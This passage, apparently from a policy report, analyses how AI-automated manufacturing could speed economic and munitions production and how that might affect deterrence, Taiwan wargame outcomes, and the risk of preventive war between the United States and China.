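| Robots and AI cost nothing | 1.1 years | 0.8 years |
| A robot body costs $30,000, and AI needs data centres | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| Mining and energy become more expensive | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Building and installing take time | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| People consume part of the growing output | 3.0 | 2.2 |

The doubling time of roughly one year therefore depends on plants running almost continuously and owners reinvesting nearly everything. Binder's article also gives a doubling time of 20 months for an economy that reinvests half its output, which is close to the model's result before the allowances for mining, energy and delays. In his calculations, a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips lengthens the doubling time by about 70 percent, to 2.1 years at present operating hours, although the article says it would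 make no significant difference.

### The slow first doubling

No present-day economy has the right mix of industries for this kind of growth. Suppose the invented economy starts with 20 machines in machine works and 80 in steelworks, and cannot move machines between the two. It can build only 40 new machines in the first year, although it has steel for 160. If it puts all 40 into machine works, it builds 120 the next year. After two years it has 260 machines, compared with 400 in the balanced economy.

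In the second part of the series, Binder models this transition for the United States while keeping consumption at or above its present level. Output of machinery and metals doubles within months, because today's output is small compared with what rapid growth needs. Electricity and other utilities grow slowest, since they are already large and need a lot of equipment. He treats them as the best single measure of the economy's size. Their output takes 2.4 years to double if plants run around the clock and nothing delays construction. With realistic construction delays and saving rates it takes four to five years, and in a cautious case nearly seven. If the country saves half its income and construction takes half a year, the first doubling takes 4.3 years and the second takes 2.3 more.

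Binder's model has a planner who always invests in the right industry, but real investors and ministries make mistakes, as the US Army did with its shell plant at Mesquite. The tables can show that a shortage of steel or machinery would not by itself hold a fully automated economy to today's growth rates, but not that anyone will build such an economy. The person who reposted Moorhouse's (2026) podcast interview with Binder on a discussion forum also complained that the calculations establish a possibility but not its likelihood.

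Even output that doubles every year grows slowly compared with the rate at which a war can use up missiles. At the rate of firing in early 2026, the American stock of Patriot interceptors would have lasted about 77 days. An industry that doubled its output every year would raise it by only 16 percent in that time. Going from 600 Patriots a year to the 11,000 needed to match that rate of firing would take 4.2 doublings, or just over four years. Such growth would help a state that began expanding years before the war, or one that could hold out for years after it started.

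### Robot factories in China and the West

In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Denain and Rivière (2026) ask how many robots the world could make if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work, with ordinary human managers and workers in charge. They leave out robots that build robots, which they expect to matter only after the first few waves of production.

The table gives their estimates of output in 2025 and of what the world could make by the end of 2030 if demand jumped at the end of 2027.

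| Type | Made in 2025 | Recent doubling time | Clearly achievable a year by end of 2030 | Possible if more goes well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid robots | 16,000 | 6 months | 1.5–3 million | 5–10 million |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months | 2–5 million | 8–15 million |
| Drones | 16 million | 33 months | 100–200 million | 300–500 million |
| Robot arms | 570,000 | 8 years | n/a | n/a |

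Denain and Rivière say the six-month doubling time for humanoids is a poor guide because the numbers are tiny and most buyers want the machines for research or marketing. Robot arms, which do most of today's factory work by robots, take eight years to double. They use wartime cases to check how much an emergency can speed up growth. American fighter production grew by 1.25 times a year before the demand shock of the Second World War and by 2.8 times a year after it. Synthetic rubber production took four years to grow from almost nothing.

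Building factories is the first delay. An urgent factory project in China can take six to nine months, and Tesla's Shanghai plant went from groundbreaking to trial cars in eight. A new plant takes two years or more in most Western countries, although converting an existing car factory can take six to ten months. Producing ten million humanoid robots a year would require about 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas.

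Precision reducers, the gears in a robot's joints, limit humanoid robot production more than any other part. A typical humanoid needs six planetary reducers, one type of these gears, and the world makes about three million of them a year. Even if all of them went into humanoids, output could not exceed 500,000 a year, about 30 times the 2025 figure. Denain and Rivière expect gear output to double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030 on present plans, and to rise 10- to 30-fold under a demand shock. Most other parts, such as cameras and batteries, are plentiful. Drones need fewer specialized parts and no purpose-built factories, so their makers could raise output sooner, as Ukraine's workshops did.

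Binder compares his results with these figures. His model has about 20 million robots four years after full automation, which is a little optimistic but of the same order of magnitude. In both studies, the build-up takes several years even when money is not a constraint.

### How long a head start a smaller state needs

Suppose two states will grow at the same rate once they automate, and one has an industry R times smaller. The smaller state starts first and doubles its output every D months while the other stands still. After a head start of H months it has multiplied its output by 2^(H/D). When the larger state starts growing at the same rate, the ratio between them stops changing. The smaller state ends up ahead only if 2^(H/D) is greater than R, which means

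H > D × log2(R)

The logarithm is the number of doublings needed to close the gap. A threefold gap takes 1.58 doublings, which is 19 months if the doubling time is one year and 32 months if it is 20 months. The table applies the formula to shares of world manufacturing in 2023 and 2024.

| Smaller and larger state | Size of gap | Head start needed, 12-month doubling | Head start needed, 20-month doubling |
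|---|---|---|---|
| United States and China | 1.7 | 9 months | 15 months |
| Japan and China | 5.8 | 30 months | 51 months |
| Russia and European Union | 8 | 36 months | 60 months |
| South Korea and China | 9.7 | 39 months | 65 months |

The formula holds only if the two states do not trade, copy each other's machines or bomb each other's factories, and if both have the materials to keep growing. R should measure industry that can make weapons, and total manufacturing is a poor measure of that, as Russian and European shell output showed.

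If output is slow to double at first, a state with a head start takes longer to overtake a larger rival. Binder writes that a two-year head start means four times the production, which is true once output doubles every year. But if the first doubling takes 4.3 years, a state's output rises by at most about 40 percent in the first two. A state with a third of its rival's output would need about 5.6 years to catch up if the rival had not yet started. If the rival starts before then, a 19-month lead can still be enough, but only after output in both states is doubling every year.

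Slow construction can also cancel a lead in AI. If the United States obtained AGI 15 months before China but took 15 months longer to build its first robot factories, both countries would open them at the same time and China would stay ahead in manufacturing. The United States could recover most of that time by converting car plants.

Head starts matter less when growth rates differ. A state that reinvested everything and doubled every 12 months would take about four years to close a threefold gap with a state doubling every 20 months. Binder thinks competition would push governments to reinvest heavily. Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a podcast summary, raises the possibility that authoritarian states would have an advantage here and could win the industrial race after losing the race to AGI.

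### Whether one country could outgrow the rest

If two economies grow at the same steady rate, the ratio of their sizes stays the same. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Davidson considers growth that speeds up as an economy gets larger, because higher output allows more robots and more research. In his simplest version, the growth rate is proportional to the size of the economy. A country twice as large as another then grows twice as fast, and the leader ends up with almost all the world's output.

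Davidson then considers objections to the idea. Countries trade, so the relevant unit is a trading bloc. The United States has about a quarter of world output, and the rest of the world would outgrow it if those countries traded with one another. A country would therefore need more than half of world output to start with. He thinks a lead in AI could give a country that share, since Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. The United States and its allies together already have more than half.

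No country can make everything it needs, especially advanced chips. Davidson imagines that a sudden end to trade might cut every country's output to a third of its previous level, and judges that a leader might accept the loss because growth would soon reverse it. If output doubled every year, recovery would take 19 months. A government at risk of war may be less willing to accept reduced output for that long.

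Davidson finds copying the hardest objection to answer. A follower can take apart a robot or hire the engineers who designed it, which costs less than inventing it. Most of the world's factories and manual workers are also outside the United States, so American AI companies would earn most by selling their services to, say, German manufacturers, who would build the robots in Germany. He concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the world only through a large, well-coordinated effort to stop technology spreading. A reader commenting under *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* argues that even a small nation could do it with a long enough lead in AI, provided that nobody attacked or blockaded it, which would be hard to ensure in a war.

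The RAND report *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma 2026) models two blocs and tracks the gaps between them in AI quality, use and hardware. Its thousands of simulations vary the assumptions and give the leader a head start of three months to two years. The gap closed in about a fifth of the runs. In 39 to 62 percent of runs, depending on the length of the head start and how fast investment could move, the leader's income reached a hundred times the follower's within 20 years.

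These percentages depend on the ranges Sytsma chose and are not probabilities. One parameter in his model determines whether a lead in AI reinforces itself, and he drew it at random between −0.30 and 0.50. Five eighths of the runs therefore had self-reinforcing AI from the start, and 96 percent of the hundredfold gaps came from such runs. Sytsma describes the results as a guide to how the forces interact and warns against reading them as forecasts. The model supports the narrower finding that a temporary lead fades when technology spreads quickly and lasts when AI improves itself faster than others can copy it.

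### Tasks that resist automation

Most economists expect far slower growth, mainly because some tasks will stay hard to automate. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, call these tasks weak links. If production needs every task, speeding up most of them helps little while a few stay slow. A missile plant with 700 seekers, for example, can finish only 700 missiles, however fast it makes the other parts. Jones and Tonetti attribute around half of past growth to automation, according to Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026).

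Their projections for AI are modest. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) quotes figures from their paper in which output is 4 percent higher by 2040 and a growth explosion might become detectable some time after 2100. Their fastest scenario reaches growth of 13 percent a year by 2040, according to Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026). Bayesian Investor forecasts at least 30 percent. At 13 percent, output doubles every 5.7 years, and a state would need a nine-year head start to close a threefold gap in output.

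Other economic estimates are lower still. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) reports Daron Acemoglu's upper bound, a rise in total factor productivity of 0.66 percent over ten years. Binder replies that this estimate in effect assumes that AI stays at its 2023 abilities. In a RAND growth model, AI agents could raise annual growth by 3.8 percentage points. Added to ordinary growth of about 2 percent, that would double output roughly every 12 years.

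Binder responds that people can get around weak links by moving to the tasks machines cannot do. If humans must still do one task in 20 and all workers move to it, output can grow 20-fold before workers run short. By then, he argues, AI will probably have automated that task too. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) also finds that tasks resistant to automation need not prevent rapid growth if automation advances quickly enough, though its evidence is indirect and it is mainly about AI research.

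The 20-fold figure holds only if anyone can do the remaining task. A missile maker's last human tasks might be certifying explosives or judging a faulty seeker, and the number of specialists who can do them cannot grow from a few hundred to thousands in a year. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* similarly argues that the cost of having people check what AI produces could limit growth more than the cost of automation. This could matter especially for weapons, which need more checking than most goods.

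The two sides disagree partly because they measure different things. Jones and Tonetti study the whole economy, where slow progress in services holds down total growth. Binder counts physical output, such as steel, which mills can keep producing despite a shortage of human nurses or singers. Physical output is the better measure for war, but weak links in mining, chemicals and weapons testing would still limit the supply of missiles. No model yet covers those industries task by task.

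### Adoption, old data, energy and regulation

New technologies usually take years to spread. Binder accepts this but argues that a delay of a few years is small compared with the uncertainty about when AGI will arrive. That is a fair answer on whether rapid growth will happen, but delays matter more for how states rank against each other. If output doubles every year, a state that adopts the technology three years after an equal rival falls behind by a factor of eight.

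His tables are also from 2017. In the third part of the series he repeats the calculation with American tables back to 1947 and finds that the older economies could have copied themselves more than twice as fast, because they used less machinery per unit of output. If robots made labour cheap, owners could return to some of those methods. He also removes offices and other things only human workers need, and estimates doubling times of four to eight months, with much uncertainty about each change. Tables for 18 other industrial countries give growth rates similar to the American one. He found no reliable data for China but expects somewhat faster growth there, since its industry uses more labour.

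A reader of the first part questioned whether factories for advanced chips could double every year. Binder answered that chips are a small share of the equipment the economy needs, but acknowledged that a broad industry category in the data might hide the problem. A state could still make most weapons with older chips.

Energy slows growth more than metals do. Binder calculates that building an economy four times as large would use up most of the world's oil. Coal and gas would last longer, but burning them on that scale would severely damage the climate. Relying on solar panels with batteries, or on nuclear plants, would cut the growth rate from 0.79 to between 0.45 and 0.50 a year, so output would double in about a year and a half, not counting construction delays. His solar estimate includes only four hours of storage, which he acknowledges is too little for a reliable supply. Electricity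 particularly constrains Japan and South Korea because they depend on imported fuel.

Governments might forbid the build-out. Binder expects regulation to slow it but thinks a lasting ban would need nearly every country's agreement, because any state that allowed the robots would become much richer within a few years. In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) reviewed nine arguments against explosive growth, including regulation and production bottlenecks, and judged such growth plausible but high confidence in it unwarranted. Governments may also regulate civilian and military industry differently, for example by restricting robots in shops and hospitals but allowing them in shell plants.

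### From office work to factory work

All of these growth estimates depend on AI that can do physical work. Binder argues that AI able to do any remote job could also control a robot, because some remote jobs already demand spatial reasoning and quick reactions. He points out that people have handled radioactive material with remote-controlled arms since the 1940s, and have built underwater structures and performed surgery through machines. He says the arms were good enough and lacked only a cheap controller.

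Remote control shows that machines can do much skilled work when a person guides them, but not that AI will soon guide them equally well. The Siemens robot often failed to pack a bag of accessories, so its control still needed much improvement. Davidson and Hadshar expect physical work to be automated later than office work, partly because companies have far less data on how people do it. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) builds a growth model around the possibility that some physical work will be very hard or impossible to automate. In the model, if even one essential physical task is impossible to automate at any price, people still have a role in production however much computing power the economy has. If the task is only very expensive to automate, their role depends on how much computing power is available.

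If AI could plan and design but not handle parts, states with large industrial workforces would have an advantage. China and the European Union would have the workers and factories to use the AI, but a small rich state could not replace the workers it lacks.

### When such AI might arrive

Forecasts differ by decades, partly because they refer to different milestones. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) forecasts the arrival of an "automated coder", meaning AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it. One of the project's forecasters moved his median date, by which he thinks there is a 50% chance that such AI will exist, from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the forecasts slightly earlier, and the forecasters were somewhat more confident in them because their modelling and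 evidence had improved.

Among the longer forecasts, Erdil and Besiroglu said in 2025 on the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *AGI is Still 30 Years Away* that AGI was decades off. The 30 years in the title would put it in the mid-2050s. Progress since then has been fast enough to count against the longest forecasts, though the sharpest gains have been in software and mathematics. Binder says nobody knows whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2050.

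If AGI arrived in 2028 and could run robots at once, Binder's central estimate implies that American electricity output would first double in 2032 or 2033. If it arrived in the mid-2050s, the doubling would come in about 2060. Neither date marks the arrival of a fully automated arms industry. Lockheed Martin plans to make 2,000 Patriot interceptors a year by 2030, and that plan would have succeeded or failed before either doubling.

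## Whether automated production would make deterrence steadier

Deterrence means keeping an opponent from attacking by making it expect to fail or to lose more than it would gain. A state that can replace its weapons quickly may be better able to deter its rivals, but only if they know about its factories and their leaders think about long wars before starting them. The evidence that leaders do so is mixed.

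### Quick victories and long wars

In *Conventional Deterrence* (1983), the political scientist John Mearsheimer asked why some states attack and others hold back in confrontations without nuclear weapons. He concluded that most attackers believe, often wrongly, that they can win quickly and with few losses through a blitzkrieg, a fast armoured thrust that makes the defending army collapse. Leaders who expect a war of attrition usually hold back.

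Mearsheimer's first cases come from 1939 and 1940. Britain and France declared war on Germany over Poland but did not attack it. Hitler wanted to invade France soon after Poland fell, but his generals at first stopped him because they were not confident of winning. Germany attacked in May 1940, after the army adopted a plan to send tanks through the Ardennes forest and trap the Allied armies to the north. Mearsheimer applied the same reasoning to the Cold War in *Why the Soviets Can't Win Quickly in Central Europe* (1982). He thought a Soviet-led invasion would stall because surprise was unlikely, the attackers would mobilise too slowly, and NATO troops could hold the towns along the route.

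Some leaders attack for political reasons even when they think military success is unlikely. In the interview *Conventional Deterrence*, Mearsheimer (2018) named Japan's attack on the United States in 1941 and Egypt's on Israel in 1973 as the classic cases. He expected China to be hard to deter over Taiwan because it is so committed to ending the island's independence.

A critic in Military Strategy Magazine objects that Mearsheimer's analysis of NATO neglected the alliance's plans, doctrine and force structure. Other analysts criticized the rule of thumb that an attacker needs about three times the defender's strength where it tries to break through. The cases are also biased, because wars that break out leave far more evidence than wars that leaders quietly decided against.

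Mearsheimer told interviewers that he expected AI and autonomous weapons to make conventional deterrence neither more nor less likely to work. He was talking about battlefield weapons, and the interviewers did not ask him about factories.

### Deterrence by capacity

In Mearsheimer's account, attackers typically fear a long war, but Benjamin Jensen, who directs the Futures Lab at CSIS, worries about attackers that would welcome one. In CSIS's *Reindustrialization and Great Power Competition*, published in July 2026, he argues that an enemy who knows American missiles will run out can accept a bad first month and then win by attrition.

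Planners usually divide deterrence into capability (having the weapons), credibility (convincing others that you would use them) and communication (making the threat clear). Jensen adds capacity, the ability to replace and repair weapons, and treats it as a multiplier on the other three. In his chart, an attacker's expected result against a well-armed state with small stocks is negative for about the first 30 days of war and then turns positive. Deep stocks and fast production keep it negative for longer. He wants every major American war plan to include an annex on expected munitions use, replacement rates and supplier bottlenecks, and he wants the government to make its capacity visible.

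The prospect of a war of attrition deters an attacker only if it doubts it would win one. A defender's factories can create that doubt, but they do little to deter an attacker that expects to win in three weeks, before new missiles arrive. Jensen's argument therefore supplements Mearsheimer's.

Suppose a defender has 1,000 interceptors, fires 20 a day and receives 2, so its stock lasts 56 days. Its rival thinks the prize is worth up to 80 days of war and expects to win once the interceptors run out, so it attacks. If the defender received 10 a day, its stock would last 100 days and the rival would not attack. The example leaves out the rival's own shortages and its chance of winning sooner.

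### Whether leaders count factories

Jensen asserts that China, Russia and Iran discount American threats when stocks are low, but he describes no case in which a leader decided for or against war because of an opponent's factories. *Production Is Deterrence* (2023), from the Center for a New American Security, made an earlier version of the claim, that a healthy missile industry would be a powerful deterrent to China. It offers no historical test either.

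Some leaders have attacked countries they knew could outproduce their own. Japan's leaders knew in 1941 that the American economy was several times larger than theirs. Admiral Yamamoto, who planned the attack on Pearl Harbor, had told the prime minister that he could do well for six months or a year but had no confidence after that. But an American oil embargo was running down Japan's reserves, so waiting looked worse to them than fighting.

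Other leaders got the numbers wrong. In June 1942 Hitler told the Finnish commander Carl Gustaf Mannerheim that he would have called anyone crazy who told him how many tanks the Soviet Union had. A Finnish sound engineer secretly recorded the conversation. Soviet tank production could not deter Hitler because he did not believe it was that large.

Evidence from China is thinner. The German Marshall Fund (2026), an American think tank, lists what it thinks Xi Jinping would risk in a war over Taiwan: economic disruption, heavy military losses, social unrest and sanctions. The list does not include American factories, but they could still matter by prolonging the war, which would probably make all four worse. The only direct testimony from an opponent in CSIS's *Is the United States Prepared for a War with China?* is Soviet. Defence minister Dmitry Ustinov told Warsaw Pact ministers that the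 military balance was "at the moment not in our favor", but he was reacting to new American weapons and tactics, not to production.

Leaders respond to their own shortages, as when a lack of interceptors reportedly led President Trump to call off an attack on Iran. There is also good evidence that they weigh how long a war will last, but only weak evidence that they study an enemy's production rates and hold back because of them.

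### What the Taiwan wargames found

*The First Battle of the Next War* (Cancian, Cancian and Heginbotham, 2023), the best-known public study of a war over Taiwan, describes a wargame of a Chinese invasion in 2026 that was played 24 times. One team played China, and the other played the United States, Taiwan and Japan. Each turn represented three and a half days, and dice, tables and computer programs determined the outcome of each fight. The designers based the rules on weapons data and on past landings such as Normandy. Three runs used the assumptions they thought most likely, and the rest varied those assumptions.

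The invasion failed in most runs, but with heavy losses. In three to four weeks the United States typically lost two aircraft carriers and fired about 5,000 long-range missiles. In every scenario it used up its LRASMs, stealthy anti-ship missiles that aircraft can launch from a safe distance, within the first few days. Aircraft then had to attack with shorter-range missiles, and the Chinese shot down more of them. Running out of the best weapon increased US losses but did not usually cause defeat.

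*Conflict in the Western Pacific and the Defense Industrial Base*, a set of slides by Cancian, Cancian and colleagues, later updated the figures for a House committee. It assumed that American forces in the Pacific would have 440 LRASMs in 2028, and all were gone in three to seven days. Heritage Foundation's *Chapter 6* (2026) puts LRASM production at 115 a year, or about two a week. A factory ten times as productive would deliver about 20 more during that first week, so automation could help in such a war only by building up the stock beforehand. It could matter more afterward, since the slides put losses at 15 large surface warships and American yards could replace only three a year even in a surge.

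*Chapter 2* of the TIDALWAVE study by Heritage, a conservative think tank in Washington, models a longer war using a spreadsheet that tracks fuel and munitions day by day for a full year (Creirie and Gustafson, 2026). Its four scenarios vary how hard the United States and China prepare and how hard they press each other. Forward stocks of American precision weapons run out in about 25 days, before the main fighting begins on day 30, and the supply system fails by about day 120. According to Fox News, which reported findings that Heritage had redacted from the published study, American forces become unable to continue in less than half the time it takes China's.

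The munitions shortage in the model appears to ease later because China has destroyed the ships and aircraft that would have fired the missiles. In the most intense scenarios, some missiles go unused (Greenway and Gustafson 2026, *Executive Summary*). Producing more missiles would not help a force that had lost its launchers.

| Study | Method | Runs | Period covered | Main finding on supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
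| CSIS invasion games | Two teams, fixed combat rules | 24 | 3–4 weeks | LRASMs gone within days in every scenario |
| CSIS blockade games | Wargames of a Chinese blockade | 26 | n/a | n/a |
| CNAS exercise for the House | Teams discuss moves | 1 | 6 days | China's team banned exports of materials for American weapons |
| Heritage's TIDALWAVE | Spreadsheet model | 4 scenarios | 365 days | Forward precision stocks gone in about 25 days |

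These studies have different limitations. TIDALWAVE scripts the rate of fighting, so its commanders do not ration missiles as real ones do, and it is intended to find weaknesses, not to predict events. It also rules out American attacks on China's oil reserves, which lets China fight for longer. *Lights Out?* (Cancian, Cancian and Heginbotham, 2025), the blockade study, usually kept each game at one level of escalation, but warns that a real blockade would probably not stay at one level (copy at The Republic of Agora, 2025). Pettyjohn, Wasser and Metrick ran the CNAS exercise only once and call its lessons preliminary.

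All of the studies start after China has decided to use force. CSIS told the players in its invasion games to choose the best strategy, not to forecast what their governments would do. The studies can estimate how a bigger stock of missiles would affect a war, but not whether it would have stopped China from starting one.

### How automation could change the decision to attack

The same factories can prevent a war between the hypothetical defender and its rival in one case and fail to in another. In each row below, the rival attacks if it expects the defender's interceptors to run out before the war becomes too costly.

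| Case | Days the stock lasts | Days of war the rival would accept | Rival's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 interceptors a day | 56 | 80 | Attacks |
| Automated production, 10 a day | 100 | 80 | Holds back |
| 10 a day, but the rival thinks it is 2 | 100, though it expects 56 | 80 | Attacks by mistake |
| 10 a day, but the rival destroys the factories on the first day | 50 | 80 | Attacks |
| 10 a day, but automation halves the rival's cost of each day of war | 100 | 160 | Attacks |

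Automated production steadies deterrence most when both sides can replace their losses and both know it. Neither can then expect to outlast the other without heavy losses, so an attacker would face the long stalemate that Mearsheimer argues attackers try to avoid. That attacker might look harder for a quick win, so the defender would also need forces that could survive the opening weeks. In the CSIS invasion games, 90 percent of aircraft losses happened on the ground. Better shelters and more dispersed bases could reduce such losses.

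Production capacity also deters the side with less of it. If Chinese factories, which already install far more robots than American ones, also gained more from AI, an American president might expect to lose a long war and decide not to defend Taiwan. Deterrence could then look steady because the United States had given way.

### Capacity that rivals cannot count

Satellites can photograph shipyards and missile silos, but they can't show what a car-parts plant could make after a software update. If AI lets ordinary factories switch to weapons quickly, rival governments will know less about how much each could produce in a war. A government could then attack a state much stronger than it appeared, as Hitler did when he invaded the Soviet Union in 1941.

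Uncertainty can also make leaders cautious, because an attacker that can't count a rival's factories may assume the worst. But hidden capacity would deter the attacker only if it believed the factories could turn out finished weapons in time. Seekers and motors would still be scarce, so an attacker that counts only finished missiles may be nearly right about how many its rival would have in the first year of a war.

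A government could prove its capacity by letting foreign observers watch a peacetime trial at full output. That would be more convincing than a contract that Congress has not fully funded. But openness can also expose weaknesses. Jensen asks the Pentagon to identify and fix the 25 worst bottlenecks among its smaller suppliers, and that list would be useful to an enemy. The government could publish total output and keep the suppliers' names secret.

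### Factories as first targets

The economist Thomas Schelling wrote of the American fleet at Pearl Harbor that "a fine deterrent can make a superb target". The United States had moved the fleet there from San Diego partly to discourage Japan, which put it within Japan's reach. A few large automated plants could be a similarly tempting target if a state relied on them instead of a stockpile. In the example above, production of 10 a day deters the rival only while the factories are standing.

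Greenway and Gustafson list China's fixed munitions plants and storage sites among its weaknesses. They estimate that strikes on these sites could limit China to 90 days of intense fighting in the air and 120 to 140 days at sea, and they argue that the United States must exploit such weaknesses early. A Chinese planner who took that advice seriously would have a reason to strike first in a crisis or to build more plants underground.

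The CSIS invasion games suggest that factories would make poor first targets. Cancian and colleagues found that attacks on industry on the Chinese mainland needed a massive air campaign, took a long time to affect the fighting and diverted forces from attacking the invasion fleet. They advise American planners not to count on striking the mainland, because a president might refuse permission for fear of nuclear escalation. Most American missile plants are thousands of miles from China, and attacking them would bring the United States fully into a war that China might hope to keep limited. Factories in Japan and South Korea are much more exposed. Hackers and smuggled drones could also reach distant plants, and a highly automated plant would give hackers more to attack. Building a second plant elsewhere would make any single strike less useful.

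### Wars that cost fewer lives

Robots could make war easier to start if they did more of the fighting. A government that expected to lose machines instead of soldiers would face less opposition at home and might accept a longer war. In the example, higher production deters the rival from attacking, but halving the rival's cost per day is enough to make it attack after all.

Lower losses would also help a defender by making its promise to fight easier to believe. Cancian and colleagues estimate that the United States would suffer about half as many casualties in three weeks of war over Taiwan as it did in 20 years in Iraq and Afghanistan. They worry that China might attack because it doubted that Americans would accept such losses. If uncrewed weapons cut those losses, China would have less reason to doubt that the United States would fight.

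It is also unclear how much fear of casualties restrains governments. Mearsheimer has seen little evidence that concern about civilian deaths affects the decision to start a conventional war, though he was not discussing deaths among a country's own soldiers. Russia has kept fighting in Ukraine despite enormous losses, which the use of millions of drones has not prevented.

### The window of vulnerability

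Around 1980, American critics of arms control warned of a "window of vulnerability", a period when Soviet missiles might destroy most American land-based missiles before the United States could deploy better-protected ones. Analysts now make a similar argument about conventional weapons. The United States has run down its stocks and announced a large expansion of its factories, so a rival might do better to attack before the new weapons arrive.

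CNAS's *Can the United States Sustain Its War Against Iran?* (2026) calls the campaign a success "funded by strategic risk". Doshi and colleagues ask Washington to prepare for a possible Chinese attack within two years, before some stocks will have recovered. In the running example, if another war halved the defender's stock to 500, it would last 28 days. If the factories then raised output to 10 a day and rebuilt the stock to 1,000, it would last 100 days. A rival that knew both figures would know to attack before the stock was rebuilt. Rapid automation would widen the gap between the two figures, and theorists of preventive war argue that states sometimes fight because they expect to be weaker later.

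The Soviet Union never tried to use its supposed window. CSIS's assessment of American readiness found that American stocks were already too small for a long war with China well before the Iran war. If low stocks were enough to invite an attack, China had earlier opportunities. It had not attacked Taiwan by early December 2026, nine months after the war with Iran began, though that is a short test.

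China wants its forces to be able to take Taiwan by 2027, but that doesn't mean it has decided to invade. A landing would still be extremely difficult, and failure could threaten Communist Party rule. The window claim is a good reason to buy quick-to-make weapons now, but weak evidence that China will attack.

The order in which a government expands production also matters. Buying missiles from existing lines before announcing a huge increase in future output would give a rival less reason to act quickly. Suddenly announcing a plan to multiply production tenfold in five years could give the rival more reason to do so, especially if current stocks were low.

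### Nuclear limits on a long war

Nuclear weapons could end a war between great powers before manufacturing capacity determined the winner. A nuclear-armed state that was losing by attrition could threaten to use them, which would give its enemy a strong reason to settle. On this view, the ability to replace missiles for years adds little to deterrence, because neither side expects to fight that long.

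Mearsheimer accepts that nuclear weapons make a large conventional war between two nuclear states less likely, but he still thinks one is possible, for example between India and Pakistan. No two nuclear states have fought a long, intense war, so there is little evidence either way. Russia has fought Ukraine for almost five years without using nuclear weapons, but Ukraine has none. The war in TIDALWAVE can last a year partly because Heritage excluded nuclear weapons from the model.

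Production could still matter below that limit. A state with missiles left can keep fighting without threatening to use nuclear weapons, while one that has run out must either give in or escalate. Automated factories could therefore reduce the pressure on the side that has them to escalate, and increase it on the side that is falling behind.

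## How the prospect of industrial power affects the race for advanced AI

A state that expects to lose a long war ten years from now may decide to fight before its rival grows stronger. If AI will one day let states build many more factories, it could see a rival's lead in AI today as the start of its own decline. Theorists of war have worked out when the fear of decline can lead to fighting, and researchers have since applied that work to the United States and China.

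### Promises a rising state cannot make

War is destructive, so two states should nearly always be able to find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why they sometimes fail to. One of his answers is that nobody can force states to keep their promises. He compares them to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight a duel, but who would each most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can trust a truce, and a long relationship doesn't help because a gunslinger who has been killed can't punish the one who betrayed him.

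A similar problem arises when one state is growing stronger. It can promise to keep treating its rival well, but the rival knows the growing state will gain by demanding more once it is stronger. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) showed that large, rapid shifts in power explain wars over a rival's future strength, surprise attacks, and fights over territory that would strengthen whoever held it.

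Suppose two states divide a prize worth 1 in each of ten periods. If they fight, the winner takes the prize in every remaining period, and the war reduces each side's payoff by 1. The states are equally strong today, so the declining state expects 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4 from fighting now. Next period its chance of winning will drop to 0.2. The rising state can offer it all of this period's prize, but after that needs to give it only what it could get by fighting, 0.2 × 9 − 1 = 0.8. Peace is worth at most 1.8 to the declining state, so it fights. If its chance of winning falls only to 0.45, peace is worth up to 1 + (0.45 × 9 − 1) = 4.05, and it does not fight.

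The table shows the declining state losing the same strength slowly, at 0.05 a period, until it reaches 0.2 in period 7.

| Period | Chance of winning | Value of fighting now | Most that peace can offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 4.00 | 4.05 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 3.05 | 3.20 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 2.20 | 2.45 |
| 4 | 0.35 | 1.45 | 1.80 |
| 5 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 1.25 |
| 6 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.00 |

The declining state never gains by fighting, because the rising state can always offer it enough to keep the peace for one more period. The rising state has to concede a lot at first, giving up 0.95 of the first period's prize.

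In this example, making war more damaging does little to prevent it, because fighting now and fighting later become less attractive by the same amount. After a sudden drop to 0.2, the declining state prefers peace only if the damage it would suffer from war exceeds 4, or 40 percent of everything at stake. Nuclear war would easily do that much damage, but most conventional wars would not.

The historical evidence for the theory is mixed. German generals in 1914 wanted to fight before Russia finished enlarging its army, which they expected by about 1917. But the United States overtook Britain as the world's largest manufacturer in the late nineteenth century without a war between them. American officials also considered attacking China's nuclear sites before its first test in 1964 and decided against it.

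Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro narrowed the theory in *Known Unknowns* (2014). They pointed out that most large, rapid shifts in power come from decisions to arm, and that a rival can deter them by threatening to attack, provided it can see the arming. In their model, peace holds when both sides can observe each other's investments. War becomes possible when a state might arm in secret, because its rival may attack on ambiguous evidence even if the state is not arming. Their main case is the American invasion of Iraq in 2003.

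The same problem can also keep a war going. Powell cites a count of 78 wars between states from 1816 to 1985, which lasted about 15 months on average, though 13 lasted three years or more. Hidden strength can explain why a war starts, but it explains the later years poorly, because by then each side has seen what the other can do. A promise that neither side could trust at the start is still untrustworthy in the third year. If a ceasefire would let the side with faster factories rearm first, the other side has a reason to refuse it, so automated production could prolong a war even if it did not help cause it.

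Powell describes another reason for war that doesn't depend on a shift in power. A state may attack because paying for deterrence year after year would cost more than trying to remove the threat. Cheaper weapons would weaken that motive, unless the rival's weapons also became cheaper and the state had to buy more of its own to deter it.

### The lag between software and factories

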